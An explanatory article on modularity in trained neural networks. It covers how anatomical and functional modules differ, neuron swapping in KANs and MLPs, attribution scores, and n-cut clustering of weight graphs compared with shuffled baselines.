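# Anatomical and functional modularity in trained neural networks: how modules are defined, found and tested

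## What is the difference between a module in the wiring and a module in the function?

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of units called neurons. Connections run from each layer to the next, and training adjusts the network until its outputs fit a set of examples. A module is a part of a network, or of the function it computes, that a person can treat largely on its own.

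A module in the wiring is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. A module in the function is a part of the computation, or the mechanism inside the network that carries out that part. Researchers often search the wiring in the hope of finding functional modules. The two kinds of module sometimes coincide, but they can differ even in a network with only two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs.

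Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trace the vocabulary of structural and functional modules to Brodmann's early studies of the brain's cellular structure, and to the idea that anatomists could find the brain's organs by their structure and that each organ would have its own function. They add that nobody has conclusively established the link between structure and function even in the brain.

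### MLPs and KANs

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the standard design of neural network. Take a layer that receives n numbers, x₁ to xₙ. Its j-th neuron computes

yⱼ = σ(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)

Each w is a weight, the strength of one connection, and b is a constant called the bias. The function σ is nonlinear and stays fixed during training, so everything an MLP learns is stored in its weights and biases. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

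Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, proposed a network that puts the learned parts elsewhere. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), the j-th node of a layer computes

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

In a KAN, each connection has its own learned function φ of a single variable, and each node adds up its inputs. In the original design, each φ is mostly a spline, a smooth curve pieced together from short polynomial segments, and training adjusts the coefficients that set its shape. An MLP layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights and two biases, or eight learned numbers. The matching KAN layer has six curves. With cubic splines on a grid of five intervals, each curve has eight coefficients and two scaling factors, so the layer has sixty learned numbers. The KAN layer has more numbers to learn, but a person can plot each curve and see what the connection does to its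 input.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from one-variable functions and addition. The connection is loose, as Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues point out in their review *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025, updated May 2026), because the theorem's inner functions are the same for every target and cannot be smooth, whereas a KAN learns smooth ones from data. They also describe a formal equivalence between KANs and MLPs, and report that comparisons of the two designs, even careful ones, disagree about which performs better. For the study of modules, the important difference is that an MLP connection is a single number that gives its strength, while a KAN connection is a learned curve, so researchers must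 decide how to reduce the curve to a number before they can call a connection strong or weak.

### Why an artificial neuron has no position

Diagrams of networks show each layer as a row or column of neurons, with some neurons next to each other and others far apart. That arrangement is bookkeeping. Suppose a hidden layer feeds the next one through weights aⱼ, where hidden neuron j has incoming weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ. The next layer receives the sum

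a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

and a sum comes out the same in any order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives this as the standard argument for what mathematicians call permutation symmetry: exchange any two hidden neurons, let each keep all its incoming and outgoing connections, and the network computes exactly the same function as before. A single layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings.

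Exchanging two hidden neurons in the same layer of an MLP, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's function. Bar-Shalom, Tavory and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, credit this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and prove that it also holds for KANs, whatever kind of curve the connections carry. Exchanging two inputs or two outputs generally does change the function, because each stands for something definite, such as a temperature or a price.

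A hidden neuron thus has no neighbours, and a connection has no length, until someone assigns coordinates to the neurons. Liu, Gan and Tegmark noted in *Seeing is Believing* (2023) that the usual training objective and the most popular penalties on weights do not depend on the order of the neurons. They conjectured that this is why artificial networks are so rarely modular.

Permutation symmetry plausibly explains why existing clusters can go unseen, but it does not, on its own, explain why clusters sometimes never form. Reordering neurons changes where they appear in a drawing, but not which ones are strongly connected. If a network consisted of two completely separate halves whose neurons happened to alternate down the page, the drawing would look like a tangle.

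### Modules in the wiring

Anatomical modularity means that a network's wiring has strong connections within groups of neurons and weak connections between them. Many authors call it structural modularity. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) uses this term and defines it by communities of nodes, with denser connections within communities than between them.

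*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up to the original KAN work by Ziming Liu and colleagues, gives a second, spatial description. It defines anatomical modularity as the tendency of neurons that are close together to have stronger connections than neurons that are further apart. Artificial neurons have no position of their own, so this definition applies only after someone has placed them, and a bad placement can hide modules that a good one would reveal. Neuron swapping can find a good placement by exchanging neurons within a layer to shorten the connections. This description is broadly compatible with the first, because the positions only help to reveal clusters that are already in the network.

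A third usage of "anatomical modularity" mixes wiring with function. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), a study of recurrent networks (networks whose hidden layer feeds back into itself), uses the term to mean that neurons *with similar functions* lie close together. That is a reasonable property to look for, but under this definition an experiment cannot test whether anatomical modules have distinct functions, because a cluster in the wiring without a distinct function does not count as a module. It is safer to use "anatomical" for the wiring alone and treat function as a separate finding.

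### Two meanings of "functional modularity"

The term "functional modularity" has two meanings in the literature, and authors seldom warn the reader which one they intend.

**Decomposability of the function.** The function from inputs to outputs splits into simpler functions of smaller groups of inputs. This is the meaning in *KAN 2.0*, in the part about discovering modules in trained networks. There the network is a sealed box: the investigator may feed in inputs and observe outputs and their derivatives, and may not look at weights or hidden neurons. The simplest form of decomposability is separability, where the function is a sum or a product of functions of non-overlapping groups of inputs, for example

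f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₃, x₄)

A looser form is generalized symmetry, in which a group of inputs affects the output only through one intermediate quantity:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = g(h(x₁, x₂), x₃)

If a function depends on the coordinates x₁ and x₂ only through the distance √(x₁² + x₂²) from the origin, the distance can replace both coordinates as an input. A network with several outputs can also decompose if each output depends only on its own separate group of inputs. Tests can detect these structures from the derivatives of the outputs, without access to the network's interior.

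**Functional specialization** means that particular neurons, weights or directions inside the network serve one sub-task and not others. Most neuroscience-inspired research uses the term this way, and finding such specialization requires examining the network's internals. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the individual weights and subnetworks responsible for specific functions. Soligo and colleagues require components to be somewhat independent and specialized in what they do. Béna and Goodman draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor for a fuller list of criteria: a module carries out only part of the overall task, it responds only to particular kinds of input, damage to it leaves other modules working, and it has limited access to outside information.

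Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence of specialization. Some rely on neurons' activity. *Growing Brains* groups neurons by how much their activity varies in each of 20 tasks, and *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes functional modularity from the correlations between neurons' activities, alongside a structural score from the weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, require stricter evidence, a double dissociation in which disabling part A harms task A but not task B, and disabling part B does the reverse. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much each neuron contributes to 46 tasks from four cognitive domains, then compares the most important neurons across tasks.

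Activity is weaker evidence of a functional module than interference. Neurons can be active together because the inputs they respond to tend to occur together, and *Growing Brains* itself warns that groups found this way may disappear once the correlations in the inputs change. Interfering with a part shows whether the task depends on it.

*Growing Brains* (2023) and *KAN 2.0* (2024) have the same first author, Ziming Liu, but define functional modularity differently. *Growing Brains* uses the term for clusters of neurons that share sub-tasks, whereas *KAN 2.0* uses it for a property of the input-output function that one can establish without looking at the neurons.

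### A network where the kinds come apart

The task of copying two numbers, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, splits completely into two parts, because each output depends only on the matching input.

The obvious network for the task has two hidden neurons. The first passes x₁ to y₁ and the second passes x₂ to y₂. Four of the eight possible connections have weight 1 and the other four have weight 0. The wiring forms two separate paths and each hidden neuron computes one output, so this network is modular in both wiring and function.

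Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees. Leave out σ, so that the network is linear, and let the hidden neurons compute

h₁ = 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂
h₂ = −0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂

and the outputs

y₁ = 0.707h₁ − 0.707h₂
y₂ = 0.707h₁ + 0.707h₂

where 0.707 is short for 1/√2. Substituting the first pair of equations into the second gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ exactly. For the inputs 3 and 1, the hidden neurons take the values 2.83 and −1.41, and the outputs are 3 and 1.

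All eight weights now have magnitude 0.707, so the wiring has no clusters. If two groups each contain one hidden neuron, four of the eight connections cross between the groups, however the inputs and outputs are divided. Reordering the hidden neurons does not reveal any clusters, because all the magnitudes are equal.

The hidden neurons are no longer specialized either, because switching off either one disrupts both outputs. For the inputs 3 and 1, the outputs should be 3 and 1. Switching off h₁ changes the outputs to ½(x₁ − x₂) and ½(x₂ − x₁), which are 1 and −1. Switching off h₂ makes both outputs the average of the inputs, 2. In the unrotated network, switching off the first hidden neuron sets y₁ to zero and leaves y₂ unaffected. Yet the two networks compute the same function, so the function is as separable as before.

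Rotations by other angles also leave the function unchanged, and as the angle increases from 0 to 45 degrees the wiring goes from perfectly modular to not modular at all. A rotation by 10 degrees gives weights of magnitude 0.98 along the strands and 0.17 between them, so about 15 per cent of the total connection strength crosses between strands. The share is 37 per cent at 30 degrees and half at 45 degrees. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, state the general rule for two-layer linear networks. Such a network can be written as y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden layer almost beyond recognition, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

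Many training procedures penalize large weights, but the most common penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, does not distinguish the two networks. Four weights of 1 and eight weights of 0.707 both give a total of 4. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that solutions with the smallest sum of squares are determined only up to a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. A penalty on the sum of the magnitudes favours the network with separate strands, whose total is 4 rather than 5.66.

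### Does the example depend on linearity?

The same example can be built in nonlinear networks. In an MLP with a nonlinear σ, the function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden layer usually changes the output. But any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u), so a ReLU network can reproduce each of the two rotated neurons with a pair of its own. The resulting network has four hidden neurons and sixteen weights, all of magnitude 0.707, and still copies its inputs exactly. A KAN can also contain the example, since a learned curve can be a straight line.

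Larger nonlinear networks have a good deal of this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, and then altered it so that its hidden activity on 1,024 of the training images, laid out as a picture, resembled two elephants. The network's predicted labels stayed the same across the entire training set. (Only the labels had to stay fixed in that demonstration. The researchers also applied changes that preserve the output exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving its outgoing weights, and these too could strip the hidden activity of its resemblance to the structure of the task.)

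Something similar can arise from training alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a KAN trained to multiply two numbers used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). In *KAN 2.0*, a KAN trained on the same task used xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, while a KAN with multiplication nodes used one of those nodes. All three networks compute the same function, which separates into a factor that depends on x and a factor that depends on y, but in the two networks without multiplication nodes, both hidden nodes mix x with y.

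So two networks that compute the same function share its decomposition, however different their insides. Decomposability belongs to the function, and every network that computes the function inherits it. The wiring and the specialization belong to the particular network, and two training runs on the same data can differ in both. (Trained networks agree only approximately, and mainly on inputs like those they trained on, so in practice they share the decomposition to the same approximation.)

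Modular wiring guarantees modular function in one extreme case, when no connection crosses between two groups of neurons anywhere from the inputs to the outputs. Neither group's outputs can then depend on the other group's inputs, so the function must split too. This guarantee no longer holds once a few connections cross. Béna and Goodman found that even networks with quite pronounced clusters in their wiring specialized only weakly.

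### What modules would offer someone trying to understand a network

Modules should help interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, by leaving fewer parts to understand and letting a person study each part on its own. Soligo and colleagues argue that single neurons are a poor unit of study because a large network has too many of them and one neuron rarely means much in isolation. *KAN 2.0* argues for interpreting clusters of neurons collectively for the same reasons.

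How much a module helps depends on whether it is in the wiring or in the function. A decomposable function makes it easier to describe *what* the network computes. Tabulating a function of four inputs at ten values each takes 10,000 entries, but if the function is a sum of two functions of two inputs each, about 200 entries are enough. The saving is the same for the rotated network as for the unrotated one.

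Knowing that the function splits does not locate either piece, so it is of little use to someone who wants to find, repair or remove one ability inside the network. That requires specialization. If clusters in the wiring do distinct jobs, they are a convenient guide to specialization, because they are visible in the weights before anyone has guessed what the sub-tasks are. Locating an ability can still be possible when no neurons are specialized. In the rotated network, the quantity x₁ is still in the hidden layer as the combination 0.707h₁ − 0.707h₂, and subtracting that combination's contribution from both hidden neurons would silence y₁ and leave y₂ intact. Saha and colleagues describe modules of this sort as "rotated off the coordinate axes".

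## How does rearranging neurons make modules visible?

The order of the hidden neurons does not affect the function a network computes, so a researcher can choose the order that makes the wiring easiest to see. Neuron swapping automates that choice by exchanging pairs of neurons when doing so shortens the connections. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Seeing is Believing* as one step of a training method that also penalizes long connections. *KAN 2.0* uses swapping by itself, on networks that have finished training. Its version, auto_swap, is part of pykan, a software library for building and inspecting KANs.

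### The connection cost

The neurons first need positions. Liu and colleagues put each layer on its own horizontal line, space its neurons evenly, and stack the lines at a fixed vertical distance. The length of a connection is then the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the vertical distance between their layers. The connection cost adds up all the connections:

connection cost = sum of (length × |weight|)

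A strong connection across the whole width of the drawing adds a lot to the total, while a connection with zero weight adds nothing, however long it is. The vertical part of the length is the same for every connection, so swapping neurons cannot change how much it adds. The pykan code counts only horizontal distance.

The network from the previous section copies x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂ through two separate strands. If its hidden neurons are drawn in the wrong order, the strand from x₁ to y₁ runs through the right hidden neuron, and the strand from x₂ to y₂ runs through the left one. The left hidden neuron is at horizontal position 0 with x₁ and y₁, and the right one is at position 1 with x₂ and y₂. Each of the four connections has weight 1 and covers a horizontal distance of 1, so the total horizontal distance, weighted by connection weight, is 4. If the two hidden neurons swap positions and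 keep their connections, every connection becomes vertical, the total falls to 0, and the drawing shows two parallel strands.

In the rotated version of that network, four connections of magnitude 0.707 run diagonally, giving a horizontal cost of 2.83 in either order of the hidden neurons. The badly drawn modular network therefore started with a higher cost than this one, which has no clusters. The cost of a single drawing depends on the order of the neurons as well as the wiring. Taking the lowest cost over all possible orders removes the effect of order.

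### Searching for a better order

A layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to try. Liu and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Give each neuron a score, the sum of the magnitudes of its incoming and outgoing weights.
2. Select the k neurons with the highest scores in the layer.
3. For each selected neuron, work out the connection cost after an exchange with every other neuron in the layer. Make the exchange that lowers the cost most, or none if no exchange lowers it.
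4. Do the same in the other layers, and repeat the procedure later.

The experiments used k = 6 for formulas and k = 30 for a modular addition task. Neurons with low scores add little to the cost wherever they are placed, so skipping them makes little difference.

The pykan version omits the ranking. It takes each position in a hidden layer in turn, tries exchanging the neuron there with every other neuron in the layer, and keeps the cheapest result. A layer of ten neurons needs 100 trials, against 3.6 million possible orders. To exchange two nodes of a KAN, the code exchanges all the curves that enter and leave them, along with each node's own scale and bias. One call to auto_swap makes a single pass through the hidden layers, and a user can call it again to look for further improvements. (The code takes the number of positions from the first hidden layer even when it is working on a later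 one, so it misses some neurons if a later layer is wider.)

Both versions can get stuck because they consider only one exchange at a time. Suppose three hidden neurons, a, b and c, stand at positions 1, 2 and 3, and the inputs and outputs stay fixed. Neuron a has connections of total strength 3 to nodes at position 2. Neuron b has connections of total strength 2 to nodes at position 2 and 2 to nodes at position 3. Neuron c has connections of total strength 1 to nodes at position 3. In the order a, b, c, the total horizontal length of the connections, weighted by strength, is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Exchanging a with b or b with c raises this total to 6, and exchanging a with c raises it to 7, so the search stops. The order c, a, b would lower the total to 4, but reaching it in one step requires moving all three neurons at once.

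A better method exists for a single hidden layer between fixed inputs and outputs. The penalty for putting a neuron in a given position does not depend on where the other hidden neurons are, so finding the order with the lowest total penalty is a standard assignment problem, which algorithms can solve exactly and quickly. With two or more hidden layers, the positions in one layer affect the penalties in the next, and the problem becomes much harder.

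The version by Liu and colleagues normally swaps inputs and outputs, along with their labels, as well as hidden neurons, while auto_swap moves only hidden neurons. If the outputs of the copying network had been listed in reverse order, each strand would have to cross the drawing somewhere, and no arrangement of the hidden neurons could bring the horizontal cost below 2. Success with auto_swap therefore depends partly on the order in which the inputs and outputs are listed.

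### How strong is a curve?

For each curve in a KAN, pykan uses an *attribution score* instead of a weight's magnitude. The score estimates how much the connection contributes to the network's output.

The score depends on how much each quantity varies over a set of data. Let E(i→j) be the standard deviation of the output of the curve from node i to node j, and let N(j) be the standard deviation of the value of node j, where all its incoming curves add up. Every output node gets a score A of 1. The calculation then goes backwards, one layer at a time:

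B(i→j) = A(j) × E(i→j) / N(j)

A(i) = sum of B(i→j) over all nodes j in the next layer

B is the score of a connection and A is the score of a node. A connection scores highly if it accounts for much of the variation in a node that matters to the output.

The original KAN work used the size of the curve's output alone, which ignores everything that happens later in the network. Suppose the output receives a curve from hidden node h₁ with standard deviation 1 and a completely flat curve from hidden node h₂. The scores of these two connections are 1 and 0. If two curves enter h₂ with standard deviations of 10, they look like the most important in the network by size, but their attribution scores are 0 because nothing from h₂ reaches the output. If h₁ receives independent contributions with standard deviations 3 and 4, its own standard deviation is 5, and the two connections score 0.6 and 0.8.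 (These add up to 1.4, so the scores are not percentages of the output.)

*KAN 2.0* compares the two measures on trained KANs. For y = exp(sin(πx₁) + x₂²), the attribution score removed many first-layer connections that were active but didn't contribute to the output. For y = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², all four inputs matter equally, and their attribution scores were equal, while the older measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂. The score can also help discard irrelevant inputs. The paper describes a function of 100 inputs in which each input has half the influence of the one before. If only the first five inputs' scores stand out after training, a user can prune the other 95 and get a network small enough to read.

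The attribution score has an advantage over raw weights in a KAN because its division by N(j) cancels any rescaling of a neuron. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the connection cost and can change which swap looks best. However, the attribution score depends on the data as well as the network. A curve that is flat over one range of inputs and steep over another will look weak on some data and strong on other data. "Anatomical" modularity in a KAN therefore depends partly on activity, unlike the same measurement in an MLP.

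When a network has several outputs, pykan calculates a set of scores for each output and then averages the sets. Averaging discards information about which nodes and connections feed each output. If each output has its own module, a researcher could use the separate scores to list each module's members without drawing the network.

### Two tests on small networks

The first test in *KAN 2.0* was multitask sparse parity. The network receives ten bits and has five outputs, each the exclusive or (XOR) of its own pair of bits. For example, y₁ is 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and y₂ is the XOR of x₃ and x₄. Since no two outputs share an input, a network could solve the task with five unconnected modules. After auto_swap, modules were visible in both a KAN and an MLP, and those in the KAN were simpler.

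Modules should be simpler in a KAN than in a ReLU network, because a KAN needs only one hidden node for each pair of bits. The node can add the two bits, giving 0, 1 or 2, and a single humped curve can turn these sums into 0, 1 and 0. A ReLU network needs at least two hidden neurons for each pair, for example to compute ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the bits.

The comparison may not have been fair, however. The pykan tutorial for this task, *Interpretability 10B*, uses a KAN with ten hidden nodes and an MLP with twenty hidden neurons. Its code trains the MLP on true parity but the KAN on plain sums such as x₁ + x₂, which the KAN can represent with straight lines. The KAN also fits its easier targets less closely, with a test error of 0.077 against 0.0046 for the MLP. If *KAN 2.0* used the same code, some of the KAN's simplicity came from an easier task.

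The second test was hierarchical majority voting. Nine bits form three groups of three. Each group votes, and the output is the majority of the three results:

y = maj(maj(x₁, x₂, x₃), maj(x₄, x₅, x₆), maj(x₇, x₈, x₉))

The KAN showed this structure even before auto_swap, which only made the drawing tidier. In the MLP, the first-layer weights partly indicated which inputs belonged together, but the overall structure was unclear before and after swapping.

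In the tutorial for this task, *Interpretability 10A*, the KAN had two hidden layers of ten nodes and the MLP had two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The data contained all 512 possible combinations of the nine bits. Both networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training and test sets, with outputs above 0.5 counted as 1. So they computed the same function on every possible input, but a person could see the three groups in the wiring of only one of them.

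The MLP could have been modular. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute the majority of three bits as ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), where s is their sum. Six neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second are enough for the whole task, and the MLP had twenty in each. We can't tell from the drawing whether training found a more entangled solution or the network contained clusters that the swaps failed to bring together.

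The tidy pictures are also partly due to penalties and pruning, which, unlike swapping, change the network itself. In both tutorials, the researchers trained the networks with penalties that push weak connections towards zero. In the majority-voting tutorial, they then pruned the KAN by removing nodes with attribution scores below 0.05.

### What a drawing can prove

Swapping neurons cannot create or destroy clusters, so if the rearranged drawing shows separate blocks with no connections between them, the network has separate modules. A drawing that remains tangled is less conclusive. The network may have no modules, the search may have stopped early, or the fixed order of the inputs may keep the modules from separating in the drawing.

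Two blocks that look separate in a plot may still be linked by many faint connections. Liu and colleagues draw each weight as a line whose thickness is proportional to its magnitude, relative to the largest in the layer, and they note that their networks look sparse because the thinnest lines are hard to see. A hundred connections at 1 per cent of the maximum strength have the same total magnitude as one connection at full strength.

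A network can have short connections without having distinct modules. If each hidden neuron connects only to the input directly below it and to that input's immediate neighbours, for example, the strongest connections are between nearby neurons. This satisfies the definition of anatomical modularity in *KAN 2.0*, and the connection cost is low. But the connections form one continuous band, with no natural boundary between modules.

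The evidence for auto_swap consists of pictures of networks trained on two toy tasks. The researchers knew the modules in each task in advance and had listed related inputs side by side. The largest network in the tutorials has 40 hidden neurons, and the code trains each network from a single random starting point. Nobody could judge a network with thousands of neurons per layer by eye. For larger networks, researchers need a cluster score that they can calculate from the weights and that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

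## How are clusters in the weights found and measured?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph and scored the clusters in its weights. They then tested whether trained image classifiers split into clusters more cleanly than expected by chance.

### The weight graph and the normalized cut

In the weight graph of an MLP, every neuron is a node, and so is every input and output. An edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers, and its weight is the magnitude of the connection between them. The graph contains no signs and no biases. The normalized cut, or n-cut, uses three quantities:

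- The *degree* of a neuron is the total weight of its edges.
- The *volume* of a group of neurons is the sum of their degrees.
- The *cut* of a group is the total weight of the edges that lead out of it.

For a division into k groups,

n-cut = cut₁/volume₁ + cut₂/volume₂ + … + cutₖ/volumeₖ

Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d. The connections a–c and b–d have weight 1, and the connections a–d and b–c have weight 0.1, so every neuron has degree 1.1. The groups {a, c} and {b, d} each have volume 2.2 and cut 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2 ≈ 0.18. If all four connections have weight 1, each group has volume 4 and cut 2, and the n-cut is 1.0.

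Dividing by volume prevents trivial divisions from getting a low n-cut. Separating one weakly connected neuron from the rest cuts little edge weight, but a neuron in a group of its own adds a full 1 to the n-cut, because all its edges lead out of the group. For the copying network described earlier, the n-cut is 0 when the strands are separate, 0.30 after a rotation of 10 degrees and 1.0 after 45 degrees, although the network's function stays the same.

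The n-cut divided by the number of groups, k, is also the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of its group. The edge is chosen by picking a group at random, then picking one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight. With 12 groups, an n-cut of 9 means that, on average, three quarters of a group's connection weight goes to other groups. Twelve random groups of equal size in a uniformly connected network would have an n-cut of about 11.

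### The Q score, and a problem with layers

Network scientists often use a different score, called modularity or Q. It compares the weight inside the groups with the weight that chance would put there. Soligo and colleagues give the usual formula:

Q = (1/2m) × sum of (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m), over all pairs i, j in the same group

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, dᵢ is the degree of i, and m is the total weight of all edges. The term dᵢdⱼ/2m is the expected weight between i and j if every neuron kept its degree but spread its connections at random. The four-neuron example has Q = 0.41, and the version with equal weights has Q = 0. With an algorithm such as Louvain, which moves and merges nodes to raise Q, the number of groups does not have to be set in advance.

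A common rule of thumb from the network scientist Mark Newman, that a Q above 0.3 is evidence of meaningful communities, is unsafe for neural networks. *The Confusion is Real* (2026), a study of which classes image classifiers mix up, repeats this rule. But a network with six layers of equal width, and a connection of weight 1 between every pair of neurons in adjacent layers, has no structure apart from its layers. Dividing it into the front three layers and the back three still gives Q = 0.30 and an n-cut of only 0.4, because just one of the five sets of connections crosses the boundary.

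Soligo and colleagues trace the problem with Q to its chance model, in which any two neurons could share a connection. In the actual network, neurons connect only to adjacent layers, so a module that runs from the inputs to the outputs is long and thin, and Louvain tends to split it. For example, two separate strands that each run through six layers give Q = 0.50 when each strand is one module. Cutting each strand across the middle raises Q to 0.55.

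Their remedy merges neighbouring groups when this improves a combination of two scores. One is isolation, the share of a group's connection weight that stays inside it. The other is agreement with a second set of groups, which they calculate from correlations between the neurons' activities, so the method no longer measures the wiring alone. On small networks that steer an agent around a grid, merging raised average isolation by 16.8 per cent and agreement by 33.7 per cent.

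### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large graphs. Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation called normalized spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D. Calculate the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron.
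3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as the coordinates of a point.
4. Group the points with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue gives similar numbers to neurons that share strong connections. If the graph consists of k disconnected pieces, k of the eigenvalues are exactly 0, and all the neurons in a piece are assigned to the same point. In the four-neuron example, the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.18. The first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The second gives 1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, so k-means finds the two pairs.

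### Comparing a network with its shuffles

A clustering algorithm returns k groups from any graph, including a random one. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) points out that clustering in general clearly finds something, but that this doesn't show the result is a working circuit. Even an unusually low n-cut may mean only that a network has many weights near zero.

Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with 50 shuffled copies of itself. To make each copy, they randomly shuffle the entries within each layer's weight matrix. They then cluster the copy and record its n-cut. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, so any difference in n-cut comes from how training arranged them. They call a low n-cut *absolute* clusterability, and an n-cut that is low compared with those of the shuffled copies *relative* clusterability. If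 the trained network's n-cut is lower than all 50, the one-sided p-value is just under 0.02.

Shuffling the four-neuron graph can arrange its two strong and two weak connections in six ways. The lowest n-cut is 0.18 in two of these arrangements and 1.05 in the other four, where both strong connections meet at one neuron.

### What trained MLPs look like

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and divided each network into 12 clusters. Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. The researchers measured them again after ordinary training and after pruning, which gradually removed the weakest 90 per cent of the weights while training continued. They also trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, or with a penalty on the sum of the weights'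 magnitudes (L1) or squares (L2).

The averages for the MNIST networks, with five networks for each method, were:

| Training method | n-cut before pruning | Shuffles | n-cut after pruning | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout or penalty | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

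Every network in the first two rows scored below all its shuffles, both before and after pruning. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. The effect is reliable but modest, since even in the pruned dropout networks about 70 per cent of a typical cluster's connection weight leads out of the cluster, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled versions.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, used four clusters and 320 shuffles. It described the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, while the most clusterable group, pruned networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout, averaged 1.73, compared with 2.01 for their shuffles. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, only one of ten networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five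 had higher n-cuts than all of theirs.

The L1 results are surprising because a penalty on magnitudes favours separate strands in the copying network, yet here the L1 networks were much less clusterable than their shuffles. Fragmentation may explain this. An L1 penalty leaves few strong weights, and shuffling them can create small isolated groups that the algorithm can split off while adding almost nothing to the n-cut. In a working network, the strong weights must form paths from inputs to outputs. Filan and colleagues also found such fragments in some trained L2 networks, which had n-cuts close to zero. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero, so the L2 averages exclude the fragmented runs.

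### Does learning create the clusters?

Training on random images with random labels separates the effect of learning from the effect of pruning. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing, and their n-cut before pruning stayed at 10.29. Pruning lowered it to 9.34, almost the same as the 9.33 for the shuffled networks, so the drop came from removing weights rather than from how the remaining weights were arranged. With only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout could memorize the labels. Their n-cut after pruning was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffled networks, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled network.

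So the clusters come with learning, but they may not do distinct jobs. Networks that memorized random labels were about as clusterable as networks that learned to recognize digits, even though random labels contain no obvious sub-tasks. Showing that a cluster does a distinct job requires a lesion test.

Filan and colleagues also designed tasks meant to encourage separate processing, using inputs that squeezed two images side by side into one. In the "same" version, both images belonged to one class, which the network had to name. In the "different" version, the classes were independent and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. On MNIST, the n-cut of the pruned "different" networks was 0.72 below that of their shuffled versions, compared with 0.11 for the "same" networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap was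 0.41 for the "different" networks and 0.35 for the "same" networks, but the "different" networks had the higher n-cut.

In another test, networks had to output 512 polynomials built from the same nine terms. After pruning without a penalty, they had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffles, a larger gap than in any of the digit networks above. Networks trained on digits mixed with pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those for the two datasets alone. If a network gave each kind of image its own neurons, the mixture should have produced more clusters than either dataset.

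### Convolutional networks

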